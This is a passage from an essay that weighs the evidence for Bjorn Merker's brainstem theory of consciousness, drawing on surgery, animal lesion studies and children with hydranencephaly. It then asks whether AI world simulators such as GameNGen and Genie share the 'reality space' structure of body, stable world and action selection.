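In this version, Merker suggests that the colliculus provides the point from which all directions around the animal start, although it is not part of the structure that holds conscious contents. It can direct gaze or attention in any of these directions, including behind the animal. Whenever it selects a target, it signals the target's location to the thalamus and cortex. The locations change but the starting point doesn't, so the cortex could learn where that point is. Hering's pins reveal the ego-centre in a similar way, because lines of sight in different directions cross there. The point would then organise the best estimate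 but would not appear in it.

### How format became more important

From 2007 to 2013, Merker gave increasing weight in his texts to the format of the reality space. His 2007 description included motivational bias and premotor output alongside the spatial layout. In his reply to commentators that year, he already said that the nested arrangement was conscious by virtue of the arrangement itself, but he noted in the same sentence that the body, the world and their shared origin together help the animal turn efficiently towards what it needs.

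In *Nested ontology and causal options* (2010), Merker combined the choice of target and action with the idea of a running best estimate. The abstract of his 2012 talk still begins with the selection triangle, but most of it is about the buffer. Merker writes that the buffer's contents are conscious "as a direct consequence of the format they must adhere to", with nothing added to make them so. He now explains the format as a way for the brain to complete an estimate before the eyes move again, whereas in 2007 he explained it as a way for needs, targets and actions to interact.

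The 2013 paper deals almost entirely with sensory consciousness, mainly vision. Merker still says that action requires estimating the animal's motives as well as its surroundings, but the buffer he places in the dorsal pulvinar is for sensory circumstances. He had earlier placed the choice of the next target inside the ego-centre, but he now places it in the colliculus, outside the structure that holds conscious contents. He sees this as an advantage, because people have no conscious access to the split-second decisions that move their eyes.

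In 2013 Merker still derived the format of experience from the control of gaze, so he had not separated experience from action. But his theory was now mainly about a simulated body in a stable world, seen from a single point, and he now assigned the choice of a target to a neighbouring structure. The five features from 2007 are therefore a stricter test of whether a system has a reality space than the format described in 2012 and 2013.

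## How good is the evidence for Merker's account?

If the upper brainstem holds the interface that makes an animal conscious, an animal that loses its cortex should remain conscious, but of much less. Merker supports this claim with records of brain surgery, experiments on cats and rats, and observations of children born without most of their cortex. Nearly all of this evidence concerns where consciousness arises in the brain, and it bears less directly on what consciousness is for.

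### Operations on awake patients

In the mid-twentieth century, the neurosurgeon Wilder Penfield and his colleague Herbert Jasper treated severe epilepsy by removing areas of cortex that caused seizures. They used only a local anaesthetic, so the patient stayed awake and could talk. They stimulated the exposed cortex to find areas to spare, then removed tissue while the conversation continued.

In 1954, Penfield and Jasper summarised their experience of 750 such operations. Patients lost particular abilities or kinds of information, but removing large areas of cortex never interrupted their consciousness. The two men proposed that the brain completes its highest integration in an upper brainstem system connected to both hemispheres. Merker took this idea as his starting point.

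Penfield and Jasper also relied on absence seizures. A person having one stares blankly and stops responding, often for only a few seconds, then carries on with no memory of the gap. Some people keep moving or even speaking automatically during the seizure, so their cortex must still be organising behaviour. The abnormal waves begin in both hemispheres at the same moment, which suggested a source in the middle of the brain. When they stimulated the cortex, they accidentally triggered every other kind of seizure, but never the full electrical pattern of an absence. Jasper did produce that pattern in cats by stimulating the midline of the thalamus.

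Later research complicates this argument. In 2002, Hanneke Meeren and colleagues found that in a strain of rats prone to absence seizures, a small area of cortex became active before the thalamus did. The upper brainstem may still be necessary for these seizures, but it's not clear that they start there.

The operations show that consciousness can survive the loss of any one of the areas removed. But every patient still had a good deal of cortex, so we can't conclude that consciousness can survive without any. Merker goes further than Penfield and Jasper, who thought that their central system worked only by using the cortex.

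Adults with massive damage to the cortex on both sides usually enter a persistent vegetative state, in which they wake and sleep but show no sign of awareness. This seems to count against Merker's account. He replies that such damage also disrupts parts of the brainstem that normally receive signals from the cortex. An experiment on cats shows that cortical damage can have this effect.

### How a second injury can undo the first

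In 1966, James Sprague removed the visual areas at the back of one hemisphere in cats. The cats stopped responding to visual stimuli on the opposite side, as if they were blind there, and did not recover on their own. When Sprague then removed the superior colliculus on the undamaged side of the brain, the cats began to turn towards things on their "blind" side again. Cutting some of the fibres between the two colliculi had the same effect.

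The first operation had removed part of the cortex and left the colliculus on that side without its usual cortical input and under strong inhibition, some of it from the other side of the midbrain. The second operation relieved part of this inhibition. Merker cites a similar recovery in a human patient who had ignored one side of space after damage to the frontal cortex.

The Sprague effect is good evidence that when damage to the cortex removes an ability, the cortex may not have been its only source. The vegetative state is therefore weaker evidence against Merker than it first appears. But the Sprague effect gives Merker limited support, because the cats recovered only the ability to find and approach moving things and still couldn't tell visual patterns apart. They may also have turned towards things without any experience of seeing them.

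In blindsight, patients with damage to the primary visual cortex say they see nothing in part of their visual field, yet can often guess correctly where something is. In a comment on Merker's article, Susanne Watkins and Geraint Rees noted that moving stimuli in the blind area can activate these patients' colliculi. The activity can even vary with the emotional expression of a face the patient says is invisible. They concluded that activity in the colliculus is not enough for awareness, at least after this kind of damage.

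Merker could answer that the damage leaves the colliculus itself working abnormally, as it did in Sprague's cats. That is possible, but he would need evidence from the patients. Otherwise he could explain away any case in which the colliculus was active without awareness.

### Rats without a cortex

Other researchers have removed the whole cortex from rats. For this evidence, Merker relies mainly on a 1990 review by the neuroscientist Ian Whishaw. After recovering, the rats stand, climb, groom, swim, play and defend themselves. A casual visitor to the laboratory wouldn't notice anything wrong with them, although an expert could tell from their posture and movements. They perform as readily as other rats on several learning tests. Females that lost their cortex soon after birth can raise their own young, though less well in some respects.

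Cats that lose their cortex in infancy also move purposefully and can learn to choose between two visual signs in a maze. In intact animals, electrical stimulation of the midbrain and the region just above it tends to produce complete actions, such as exploring or fleeing. Stimulation higher or lower in the brain more often produces fragments of behaviour.

These results show that an animal can coordinate its movements with its needs and surroundings without a cortex. But the rats still have their basal ganglia, which help select actions, so the results don't isolate the midbrain's role. Alain Morin objected in *Consciousness is more than wakefulness* (2007) that nothing these rats do seems to require reflective consciousness, but consciousness as Merker defines it doesn't have to be reflective.

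Merker has a harder time answering someone who doubts that the rats have any experience at all. Complex behaviour can't prove that they do, since even an ant's body can produce some complex behaviour without a brain. The rats also respond to things at a distance, which on Merker's theory requires a simulated world. But someone who rejects the theory has no reason to treat a rat's competent behaviour as proof of experience.

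### Children born without most of their cortex

In hydranencephaly, a stroke or other event before birth destroys most of the cerebral hemispheres, and fluid fills the space. The children Merker met were missing roughly 80 percent of their brains, according to Science News' *Consciousness in the Raw*. Doctors have routinely classified such children as vegetative. In a 1999 paper, the neurologist Alan Shewmon and two colleagues reported examining four such children in their homes and judged all four to be conscious by ordinary neurological criteria.

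Merker added his own observations. He joined an internet group for the children's parents and carers in February 2003, read more than 26,000 of their messages and saved about 1,200 he found informative. In October 2004 he spent a week with five of the families, including visits to Disney World, and recorded four hours of video. The children were between 10 months and 5 years old. They smiled and laughed, fussed or arched their backs when unhappy, and preferred some toys, tunes and people to others. Some kicked hanging trinkets to make a noise, or used switches to turn on toys, and seemed pleased when it worked.

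This is useful first-hand material, but he kept fewer than one message in twenty and chose them himself. The later survey in *Consciousness without cortex* (Aleman and Merker, 2014) is more systematic. Barb Aleman, who founded the parents' group, asked 108 carers 408 questions online in 2006 and 2007, and about 90 carers answered a typical question. The paper analyses 106 of the questions that might bear on consciousness.

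| Question about the child | Carers answering yes |
|---|---|
| Does the child feel pain? | 96% |
| Can the child hear? | 93% |
| Does the child smile? | 89% |
| Does the child recognise certain voices? | 88% |
| Does the child know a family member from a stranger? | 83% |
| Can the child see? | 31%, and another 39% chose "sometimes" |
| Can the child make choices? | 27% |
| Does the child have a yes/no response? | 15% |
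| Has the child ever touched, rubbed or turned to a part that hurt? | 9% |

The carers were volunteers from a support group, and 29 of the children had died before the survey, so some answers came from memory. Parents might also see more awareness than there is. Aleman and Merker point out that the carers denied many things a hopeful parent could easily have claimed. For example, 74% said their child gave no hugs or kisses. This makes deliberate or general exaggeration unlikely, but it doesn't show that parents interpreted ambiguous behaviour correctly when they answered yes.

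The paper treats an answer as a fairly reliable description of the condition if at least 75% of carers agreed on it. But its summary of a typical child includes responding to his or her own name, which only 66% of carers reported. The better-supported items, such as telling familiar voices from unfamiliar ones, are still hard to reconcile with a vegetative state.

The survey also suggests why doctors might miss this behaviour. Most of the carers who described how their child reacted to strangers mentioned distress, avoidance or withdrawal. But some people with the condition are less responsive. The paper cites a woman in an institution who did fit the description of a vegetative state, and suggests that a lack of care and stimulation can cause this. Differences in brain damage could also explain it.

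### Could the remaining cortex explain it?

Watkins and Rees objected that the extent of the damage in Merker's cases was unclear, so the remaining cortex might account for the children's behaviour. McAbee, Chan and Erde (2000), in *Prolonged survival with hydranencephaly*, describe remnants of cortex that do not function. They also report that patients can survive for up to 19 years, even with no detectable electrical activity in an EEG, though survival alone is not evidence of awareness.

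Merker's main reply is that the children hear much better than they see, as the table shows, even though they often keep some visual cortex but hardly ever any auditory cortex. If the remaining cortex explained their abilities, they should see better than they hear. Their auditory brainstem is intact, whereas the condition often damages the optic nerve.

This is a strong argument that these children can hear without auditory cortex. It is less informative about vision, because a damaged optic nerve would make a child see poorly even if the visual cortex worked. It also leaves open whether a remnant of cortex elsewhere helps make the child conscious. Merker therefore mentions a girl whom the neurologist Eduard Gamper described in 1926. A post-mortem found no neural tissue above her thalamus, and the thalamus had not functioned, yet she had smiled in a recognisably human way. Her smile can't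 have come from the cortex, though it does not prove that she felt anything.

Merker also argues that the children have absence seizures. In the survey, 60% of carers said their child sometimes drifted into a blank, unresponsive state, and most of those who had seen it found it easy to tell when the child was "back". Aleman and Merker say that the child can only be returning to consciousness. But the carers saw the child become responsive again, and the dispute is over whether a responsive child is conscious. Nobody had recorded the children's electrical brain activity during these episodes to confirm that they were absence seizures.

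### Does the midbrain only switch consciousness on?

The midbrain could keep the rest of the brain awake while the cortex and thalamus produce experience, much as a power supply keeps a radio running but doesn't produce the music. *Consciousness without a cortex, but what kind of consciousness is this?* (2007), another of the comments on Merker's article, takes this position. It accepts that the midbrain is crucial for being awake but holds that the thalamus and cortex seem indispensable for experience and perception.

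Douglas Watt disagreed with the comparison. He observed that vegetative patients are awake without being conscious, often after extensive damage to the upper brainstem, so this region must do more than keep people awake. The inference is reasonable, but the region could be necessary for experience without being able to produce it alone. The children are better evidence on whether it can, because they are awake and also appear to recognise people.

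The philosopher Gualtiero Piccinini accepted in a blog post, *Phenomenal Consciousness without Cerebral Cortex?*, that the children are conscious in the sense of being awake, responsive and expressive. It is harder to tell whether they have felt experience, since they can't describe it. He suggested checking whether their sleep has phases like REM sleep, when people often dream, and non-REM sleep. However, REM-like phases could occur without any dream, since the physiologist Michel Jouvet found them in the 1960s in cats in which only the lower brainstem still controlled the body.

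### Testing the midbrain prediction

Merker also made a prediction that experiments on healthy people could test. He claimed that one conscious content never replaces another unless the upper brainstem system centred on the superior colliculus is involved, even when the eyes stay still. He cited one brain-imaging study in support.

Watkins, Shams and colleagues (2006), in *Sound alters activity in human V1 in association with illusory visual perception*, used an illusion in which a single flash accompanied by two beeps can look like two flashes. Participants in a scanner kept their eyes on the centre of a screen and pressed a button to report how many flashes they saw. When one flash came with two beeps, they saw a second flash on about a third of trials. Because the flash and beeps were the same on all of these trials, the researchers could compare trials that differed only in what people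 experienced.

The analysis covered 11 people. Their colliculi were more active when they saw the illusion (P = 0.03, corrected for the small region examined). An area in the right temporal lobe that combines sight and sound was also more active. Activity in the primary visual cortex rose in ten of the 11. Watkins and colleagues noted that this kind of imaging is too slow to show when each effect occurred.

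The result agrees with Merker's prediction but does little to distinguish his theory from its rivals. Someone who thinks the cortex produces experience would also expect the activity in the visual cortex, and could treat the colliculus as a source of input or attention. Merker claimed only that the study confirmed his prediction "in this particular instance", and one instance is weak support for a universal claim.

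In their comment on his article, Watkins and Rees described three possible counterexamples:

- People can see stimuli that affect only the eye's short-wavelength cones, although the colliculus receives no direct signals from those cones.
- Damage to both colliculi does not abolish awareness.
- Direct electrical stimulation of the visual cortex can make people see something, even though the signal bypasses the usual routes from the eye.

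The first and third are indirect, as they acknowledged. The cortex sends many fibres to the colliculus, so a signal from the cortex could still reach it. The second is more serious. Merker expects the loss of the colliculus to impair target selection without ending it, because other structures can partly compensate. Monkeys with such damage do make a smaller variety of eye movements and are hard to distract. But if consciousness continues without the colliculus, Merker has to specify which other parts of the system must be working. Otherwise, no injury to the colliculus could refute his account.

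Merker later proposed that conscious contents are in the pulvinar instead, which eases this problem and shifts attention to the higher-order thalamus, the parts of the thalamus that mainly exchange signals with the cortex rather than relay them from the senses. In 2025, Zepeng Fang and colleagues published recordings from electrodes in the thalamus and prefrontal cortex of patients being treated for headaches. The patients reported whether they had seen faint images. Activity in the intralaminar and medial parts of the thalamus differed between seen and unseen images earlier and more strongly than prefrontal activity did.

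That supports the view that deep structures help determine what people become aware of. But these parts of the thalamus are not the pulvinar, and Fang and colleagues interpreted them as a gate that works in a loop with the frontal cortex. Their findings therefore fit Merker's theory no better than one in which experience needs both the thalamus and the frontal cortex.

### Does consciousness guide action?

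Merker's account would be hard to defend if consciousness had nothing to do with action. The psychologists David Milner and Melvyn Goodale studied a woman known as D.F., who had lost the ability to recognise shapes after carbon monoxide poisoning. She couldn't say which way a slot was tilted, but when they asked her to post a card through it, she turned the card to the right angle. They argued that one visual pathway in the cortex guides movement largely without awareness and another supports conscious perception.

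Healthy people can also act on information they don't notice. In a 1986 experiment, Goodale and two colleagues moved a target while participants were shifting their eyes towards it. The participants corrected their reach but did not notice that the target had jumped. In *Dancing in the dark* (2013), the psychologist Bernhard Hommel concluded more generally that consciousness has no role in action control.

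But in Merker's account, consciousness helps choose the target of a movement and doesn't control the movement's details. D.F. knew there was a slot and that she was supposed to post the card. Milner and Goodale themselves compare conscious perception to an operator who marks an object for a distant robot, which then computes its own movements. Blindsight fits this division too, since patients who can point to an unseen object when asked to guess rarely reach for one unprompted.

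This answers the evidence about fine control, but unconscious information can influence choices too. In 2004, Friederike Schlaghecken and Martin Eimer showed people arrows too briefly for them to see, then let them choose freely between two responses. The hidden arrows biased their choices, but these were between two simple responses they had already prepared, so the result doesn't show that someone could choose between food and water without being conscious of either.

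Merker later placed the rapid choice of gaze targets outside consciousness, so the claim he can defend is that consciousness supplies the situation from which the brain chooses. This protects his theory from most of Hommel's challenge, but it also makes it harder to argue from these experiments that choosing is part of experience.

### Layout and choice occur together

Even if Merker is right that the rats and children are conscious without a working cortex, we would not know whether they are conscious because their brains simulate a body in a world, or because their brains also use the simulation to choose actions. A rat without a cortex finds food, avoids danger and chooses between the two, so its reality space, if it has one, serves action.

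In the survey, 73% of carers said their child could not make choices. By the survey's standard, the lack of a yes/no response and the lack of turn-taking in play are also fairly reliable features of the condition. If these children are conscious, perhaps consciousness doesn't need choice.

But the carers could report only choices they recognised, and most of the children have severe motor disabilities. In the same survey, 86% said their child turned towards sounds, and 89% said one person could comfort the child more than another could. Turning towards one sound among several is target selection in Merker's sense, and the children's preferences show that needs or feelings influence their responses. No one has measured whether the children's brains contain a body and world arranged around an ego-centre. Merker infers this layout from their behaviour, so the behaviour can't also show what the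 layout would do without choice.

A test would need a brain that had lost the capacity to choose but kept the layout, or the reverse. Paralysis and akinetic mutism, in which a patient is awake but does almost nothing, are closer to this than any case in Merker's main evidence.

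## What does a world simulator compute, and who chooses its actions?

World simulators seem to represent a world without choosing what to do in it, while in Merker's evidence these two functions occur together. This is easy to confirm for systems with published methods but harder for the newest ones, which Google combines with other models that make plans.

### How the model makes one frame

GameNGen, which simulates the 1993 first-person shooting game DOOM, is a good system to start with because its makers published their method in detail. *Diffusion Models Are Real-Time Game Engines* (Valevski, Leviathan and colleagues, 2024) describes how they retrained Stable Diffusion, a model that generates pictures from text, replacing the text input with the player's key presses.

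Suppose a player is walking down a corridor and presses the key for turning left. GameNGen then goes through four steps:

1. It takes its last 64 frames, a little over three seconds of play, in compressed form. Four numbers stand for each square of 8 by 8 pixels, so a frame takes up 5,120 numbers instead of about 246,000.
2. It converts the last 64 key presses into lists of numbers that it learned during training.
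3. It fills the new frame with random noise. A neural network then uses the earlier frames and the key presses to estimate how to turn the noise into the next frame. It does this four times, and the picture gets clearer each time.
4. A decoder turns the result into pixels. The player sees the corridor swing to the right, and the new frame joins the history that the model will use for the next one.

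Each pass of the network takes 10 milliseconds and the decoder takes another 10, which allows 20 frames a second.

The model learned to do this from recordings of play. In training, it received real frames and key presses, along with a noisy version of the frame that came next. The training procedure adjusted the network to reduce the squared error in its estimate of how to remove the noise. This error does not depend on whether the player was winning.

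When someone plays, the model generates each frame from its own earlier frames instead of real ones, so small errors accumulate. At first the picture broke down after 20 to 30 frames, even when the player stood still. Valevski and colleagues prevented this by adding noise to the earlier frames during training, which taught the model to correct flawed input. Ten people compared short clips of the simulation with clips of the real game and picked out the real game only 58 to 60% of the time.

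### The missing policy

Let x_t be the frame at time t and a_t the action that the player takes on seeing it. The simulator computes

p(x_{t+1} | x_{≤t}, a_{≤t})

This is the probability of each possible next frame, given the frames and actions so far. A player needs a policy, which is a different function:

π(a_t | x_{≤t})

The policy gives the probability of each possible action, given the frames so far. Valevski and colleagues define both a policy and a simulator, with slightly different numbering, and GameNGen is only the simulator. The program that played DOOM to produce the recordings supplied the policy then, and whoever is at the keyboard supplies it now.

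A session of play needs both functions in turn. Starting from the first frame, its probability is

π(a_1 | x_1) × p(x_2 | x_1, a_1) × π(a_2 | x_{≤2}) × p(x_3 | x_{≤2}, a_{≤2}) × …

The simulator supplies every second term. Pressing no key doesn't remove the need for the others, because "no key" is also an input.

Even a perfect world simulator would not contain a policy, which is a rule for choosing actions. It could predict exactly what every action would lead to, but those predictions alone would give no reason to prefer one action over another.

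### From Genie to Genie 4

In *Genie*, Bruce, Dennis and colleagues (2024) trained the first Genie model on 30,000 hours of internet videos of two-dimensional platform games, in which a character runs and jumps across a landscape. The videos didn't include the players' key presses, so the model had to learn what an action was. To do this, the researchers trained an extra network that took the frames so far and the next frame as input, and summarised the change between them with one of eight codes. According to *From Generation to Simulation* (2026), a survey of world models, this works because the changes that make good codes are predictable, consistent and easy to compress.

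After training, Bruce and colleagues discarded this extra network and kept the eight codes. Genie had worked out this set of actions itself, but the user chooses among them by picking a code for each frame. The user doesn't know at first what each code does, and learns them like the buttons on an unfamiliar controller.

Google DeepMind announced Genie 3 in August 2025. Its task has the same general form as GameNGen's. Parker-Holder and Fruchter (2025) report in *Genie 3* that it generates 24 frames a second, stays consistent for a few minutes and can refer back to things it showed about a minute earlier. They also let SIMA, Google DeepMind's agent for virtual worlds, pursue goals inside the generated scenes by sending navigation commands. They write that "Genie 3 is not aware of the agent's goal".

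The announcement doesn't give the model's architecture, size or training data. The Algorithmic Bridge's *Google’s Genie 3 Is What Science Fiction Looks Like* (2025) noted nine days later that there was no paper either.

In January 2026, Google opened Genie 3 to some paying subscribers in the United States through a web app. Users describe a world and a character, choose a first-person or third-person view, and explore for up to 60 seconds (Rivas, Breece and Chambers, *Project Genie*, 2026). The app generates the path ahead from their movements.

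Genie 4 followed as a preview for testers on 27 October 2026, and subscribers got access on 18 November. It generates pictures and sound, including speech from its characters, and users can change the world by typing while they explore it. It allows about one minute of continuous control, according to Mynavi News' *Google、ワールドモデル「Genie 4」提供開始 探索中の編集や環境音・会話の生成に対応* (2026), so Google has kept Genie 3 available for sessions of up to three minutes. The Indian Express' *What is Genie 4, Google’s new world model that can simulate humans* mentions a similar system, GWM Worlds 2 from the video company Runway, which also responds to users and generates sound.

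The official model page, Google DeepMind's *Genie 4*, also gives no details of architecture, size or training data. It states that Genie 4 "incorporates and builds on capabilities from the Gemini family", Google's general-purpose AI models, but doesn't specify which of these capabilities are inside the network that draws the frames and which come from separate models. We can therefore be sure that GameNGen and the first Genie have no policy, fairly confident that Genie 3 has none, and less confident about Genie 4.

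### Where a choice could enter

The user's commands are the most obvious place to look for the choice of actions. The user selects how the viewpoint or character moves, and the model draws the result, sometimes badly. Rivas and colleagues warn that characters can be hard to control or slow to respond, and Mynavi News reports that Google also lists delays in camera control among Genie 4's problems. These are faults in carrying out a command and don't show that the model preferred to do something else.

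However, the vaguer a command is, the more the model has to determine itself. At 20 frames a second, a key press determines most of what the next view should contain. One of Genie's eight codes carries at most three bits, so the model has to fill in any details of the movement that the code leaves out. An instruction such as "walk to the stream" would leave out the whole route.

The training data also contains choices. Valevski and colleagues trained a separate program to play DOOM by rewarding it for certain results, and recorded its play from its first random attempts onwards. The program chose all of these actions before GameNGen learned from the recordings. Its choices still affect the simulation, because GameNGen makes more mistakes in places the program seldom explored. The first Genie learned from videos of games in which human players chose the actions.

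Random sampling happens while the simulator is running, and nobody outside controls the result. When a player opens a door for the first time, many rooms could be behind it, and the noise that GameNGen starts from helps determine which one appears. Genie builds each frame in 25 rounds of random sampling, with a "temperature" of 2. In the usual meaning of the term, this setting makes unlikely options more likely. For example, it would change the probabilities of two options from 90% and 10% to 75% and 25%.

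The simulator selects a room in the sense that one appears and the others don't, but not because that room is better for anyone. This is more like rolling a weighted die than choosing a place to shelter, because the probabilities come from training, the researchers set the temperature, and chance determines which room appears.

In Genie 3, users could change the world itself by typing a request for different weather or a new character. Google DeepMind calls this a "promptable world event". The first version of Project Genie left this feature out, but Genie 4 has it. Once the user chooses an event, the model computes how it looks.

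Gemini can now select events as well. According to ETV Bharat's *Google Launches Genie 4* (2026), Gemini 3.8 Flash monitors the scene, breaks a task into steps, checks whether each step has worked and changes its plan if needed. Google's *Genie 4 is now available* adds that Gemini can trigger events automatically while a user explores. This is much more like choosing than random sampling is, because Gemini compares the scene with a goal and selects the next step accordingly.

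In one robotics experiment, a larger model, Gemini 4 Argon, wrote a plan and passed the steps to Genie 4 as text captions. The demonstration showed a humanoid robot playing draughts. If a caption specified which piece to move, Argon had chosen it. If the caption said only that the robot made a move, Genie 4 would have had to choose a piece while drawing the scene. Genie 4, which generates the frames, receives these plans the same way it receives a user's typed requests, though someone who counts Argon as part of the simulator could fairly say that the simulator plans.

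The characters in the scene are the hardest case. Nobody supplies the actions of GameNGen's monsters. *World Models* (2026), another survey, reports that their consistent behaviour emerged from training on gameplay video, without explicit rules. If a monster could attack or retreat, the next few frames have to show one or the other, so the model has to determine which. Genie 4's characters can also answer the user aloud, though this ability is still limited. Google DeepMind lists complex interactions between several independent agents as an unsolved problem for both Genie 3 and Genie 4. But even a character turning left instead of right raises the question of who chose that action.

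### Food and water on the screen

The hungry and thirsty animal described earlier has food behind it and water ahead. A user could prompt Genie 3 to generate that animal's view, with a stream ahead and berry bushes behind. The user could then press "forward" to get closer to the stream or turn around to see the bushes. The model can generate either approach, and it has no need of its own that would make one better than the other.

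Training doesn't give the model such a need. Suppose a training video shows a player walking to the stream. The model's error is small if it draws the stream getting closer, as in the video. The error would be just as small if the player were starving and should have gone back for the berries.

A game could display hunger as a bar on the screen. GameNGen already tracks the player's health and ammunition this way, so a similar model could probably learn to lower the hunger bar over time and raise it after a meal. But training would reward an accurate picture of starvation as much as one of a meal. The model would only have to draw hunger, whereas in Merker's selection triangle, hunger has to influence what the animal does next.

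### Does the model know what players want?

People collect food, avoid fire and run from monsters when they play, so a model trained on thousands of hours of play might have to represent what they tend to want. If so, the wants that seem to be missing from the simulator would be inside it.

To predict the next frame well, a video model that receives no actions has to learn what players usually do. Suppose that 70% of the players in its training data walked to a stream and 30% turned back for berries. The model then has to give a probability of about 0.7 to the stream getting closer. A world simulator doesn't have to learn what players usually do, because it receives the player's action as input. If the player pressed "forward", the probability that the stream gets closer is nearly 1, whatever other players preferred.

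Players' habits can still leak in. Valevski and colleagues found that if a user keeps shooting at nothing, GameNGen may make an enemy appear, because the program that produced the recordings usually shot when enemies were present. Some invented numbers show how this could happen. Suppose that an enemy is nearby 10% of the time, and that the program shoots 60% of the time when there is an enemy and 5% of the time when there isn't. The probability that an enemy is nearby when the program shoots is then

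(0.1 × 0.6) ÷ (0.1 × 0.6 + 0.9 × 0.05) = 0.57

A shot raises the probability of an enemy from 10% to 57%. The argument is partly right, because the model has learned how the program behaves. But the model uses this to infer what the world contains, whereas a player decides what to do based on knowledge of the world. Similarly, a user who kept walking across dry ground might eventually find a stream, because players in the recordings usually walked towards one.

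Valevski and colleagues also tested how much the model depends on training with purposeful play. They trained a second version on recordings of a program pressing keys at random, which contain no information about what anyone wants. They then tested both versions on human play and measured, in decibels, how closely the predicted frames matched the real ones. Higher scores mean a closer match.

| Frame predicted | Trained on purposeful play | Trained on random play |
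|---|---|---|
| The next frame | 25.06 | 24.42 |
| 3 seconds later, all places | 19.02 | 16.84 |
| 3 seconds later, near the start of the level | 20.94 | 20.20 |
| 3 seconds later, at a medium distance | 20.21 | 16.50 |
| 3 seconds later, far from the start | 17.51 | 15.39 |

Random play was almost as good as purposeful play for predicting the next frame. The difference grew over three seconds, but it was small near the start of the level and largest at a medium distance. This suggests purposeful play helped mainly by taking the program to more places. If the model had needed to learn what players want, random play should have done badly near the start too. But the measure compares pixels, so it could miss subtler knowledge of how players behave.

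A simulator can therefore learn what players want, especially when the commands it receives are vague, but it can draw what follows a key press without learning this.

### Predicting a choice and making one

Knowing exactly what players want would not make a simulator want anything. A waiter may know that a regular customer will order tea, but the customer does the ordering. The philosopher Elizabeth Anscombe drew a similar distinction in *Intention* (1957) between a man's shopping list and a detective's record of what he buys. If the man buys margarine when butter is on his list, the mistake is in his shopping, but if the detective writes "butter" when the man bought margarine, the mistake is in the record. A prediction is like the detective's record, because it is wrong if it doesn't match what happens.

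The same calculation can be used to predict actions or to choose them. Bruce and colleagues trained a separate network to predict which of Genie's codes an expert would use next in a platform game called CoinRun. When its output was only compared with recordings of the expert, the network was predicting choices. The researchers then used as few as 200 examples from the expert to translate the codes into the game's real controls, and let the network play. Its output now went to the controls, so it was choosing the moves, and it did as well as a network trained on the expert's key presses. The simulator has no such connection to the controls. It outputs a picture, and the next action has to come from elsewhere.

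This settles who chooses the actions of the user's own character, but not those of the other characters. Suppose the user watches a deer standing between the stream and the berries, and the model draws it walking to the stream. In training, a recording could have shown that this was wrong. When the model is running, there is no recording to check against, so its output determines what the deer does in the generated world, rather than only predicting it.

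A world simulator that shows a deer walking to a stream determines what the deer does, much as a novelist can write that a deer drinks without being thirsty herself. Unlike the novelist, who has her own reasons for what she writes, the simulator has only the patterns it learned from its training data. Generating the deer's path would count as action selection in Merker's sense only if the model represented the deer's thirst and used it to select the path. The model could instead have learned that deer in videos often walk towards streams.

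We can't tell from the pictures alone which of these happens, and Google DeepMind has published no account of how Genie determines its characters' behaviour. If the model did weigh the deer's thirst against its hunger, it would contain something like a policy for the deer. But it would still show the scene from the viewpoint of the user's character, whose actions come from the keyboard. In Merker's account, by contrast, the needs and the viewpoint belong to the same animal.

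## Does a world simulator share the layout of the reality space?

When someone turns right in Genie 3's forest, the trees slide to the left, as they would for a walker, so the screen shows the world from a point within it. But Merker's reality space is inside the brain, and the view on a screen doesn't establish that the simulator has a similar layout internally. A flick book can show a walk through a garden even though nothing in the book keeps track of the garden between pages.

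The comparison therefore has to separate the picture a simulator outputs from its internal state, meaning the records it stores and its network's activity while it computes the next frame. Each of Merker's five features could be in the internal state, only in the picture, or in neither.

### The body

Merker's first feature is a simulated body that can move. Many generated worlds don't have one. For example, one of the Genie 3 prompts that Parker-Holder and Fruchter published describes a drone's view of a fast flight along a canyon in Iceland. In that world, the user steers a viewpoint with nothing attached to it.

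Other simulators show part or all of a body. DOOM players see a hand holding a gun at the bottom of the screen, and GameNGen learned to draw it. A third-person view shows the whole character from behind. This matches Merker's reality space better in that it includes a whole body, but worse in that the viewpoint is outside that body, whereas Merker's ego-centre is inside the head.

*EgoExo-WM* (2026), a paper on training first-person simulators, points out that first-person video shows little of the wearer's own pose. People can't see much of themselves either, but they can feel where their feet are. A simulator would need another source of information about the body, which several research groups have supplied.

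Bai, Tran and colleagues (2025), in *Whole-Body Conditioned Egocentric Video Prediction*, trained a model called PEVA on first-person videos from people wearing motion-capture equipment. PEVA receives 48 numbers that describe a movement, rather than a key press. Three give the shift of the whole body through space, and the other 45 give the rotation of 15 upper-body joints about three axes. PEVA generates the next view from these numbers and the recent frames, so raising an arm can bring a hand into the picture.

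This makes the view depend on a moving body, much as it does in life. But the 48 numbers describe only a change of pose. PEVA predicts each new frame from one such change and between 3 and 15 earlier frames. If the wearer's left arm has been out of view for longer than that, these inputs don't specify whether it is hanging down or behind the wearer's back. PEVA keeps no running record of the body, though it could draw a likely arm when one comes into view.

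A later system, E³C (Gu, Ma and colleagues, 2026), fills this gap by giving its video generator the three-dimensional positions of the wearer's joints for every frame. A separate network converts these positions into codes that the generator can use even when a limb is hidden or out of view. The whole pose is therefore part of the system's internal state.

A brain gets its information about posture from sensors in the muscles and joints, so the fact that E³C receives every pose from outside doesn't by itself show that it fails to simulate a body. The more important difference is that Merker's simulated body also represents what the animal could do next. E³C receives all the poses for a clip at once, including those still to come, so it has no need to represent which other movements the present posture would allow.

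### Does the world stay still?

The second feature is a simulated world that stays still when the body moves. Everything in a simulator's picture shifts when the viewpoint turns, so the simulator has this feature only if the scene it depicts stays the same. If a user turns away from a tree and then back, the tree should still be there.

Genie 3 often does this. In one example from Parker-Holder and Fruchter, the trees beside an ancient temple look the same after 20 and 40 seconds, despite going in and out of view. TechSpot, citing a later Google talk, reports that the current version keeps a world consistent for about a minute, as the announcement had claimed, but that the first release did so for only a few seconds.

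A matching picture on return is weaker evidence than it seems. As Gu, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *R2M-Bench*, point out, the two frames will also match if the camera hardly moved. They therefore compare three pairs of frames from the same video. One pair shows a place on the first visit and on the return. Another is equally far apart in time but involves no return, and the last consists of frames close together. If R, B and S are the similarities within these pairs, the score is

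(R − B) ÷ (S − B)

In an invented example, a sluggish model has R = 0.85, B = 0.80 and S = 0.95, and scores 0.33. A model that moves more has R = 0.80, B = 0.50 and S = 0.95, and scores 0.67, even though its return frame is less similar to the original.

Gu and colleagues tested seven models on 100 scenes with three routes each. The score agreed moderately well with people's judgements of consistency (a rank correlation of 0.547), and even the best models did worse on longer loops. The score measures only behaviour, and a simulator could score well by reproducing an old frame, because the return shows a view it has already drawn.

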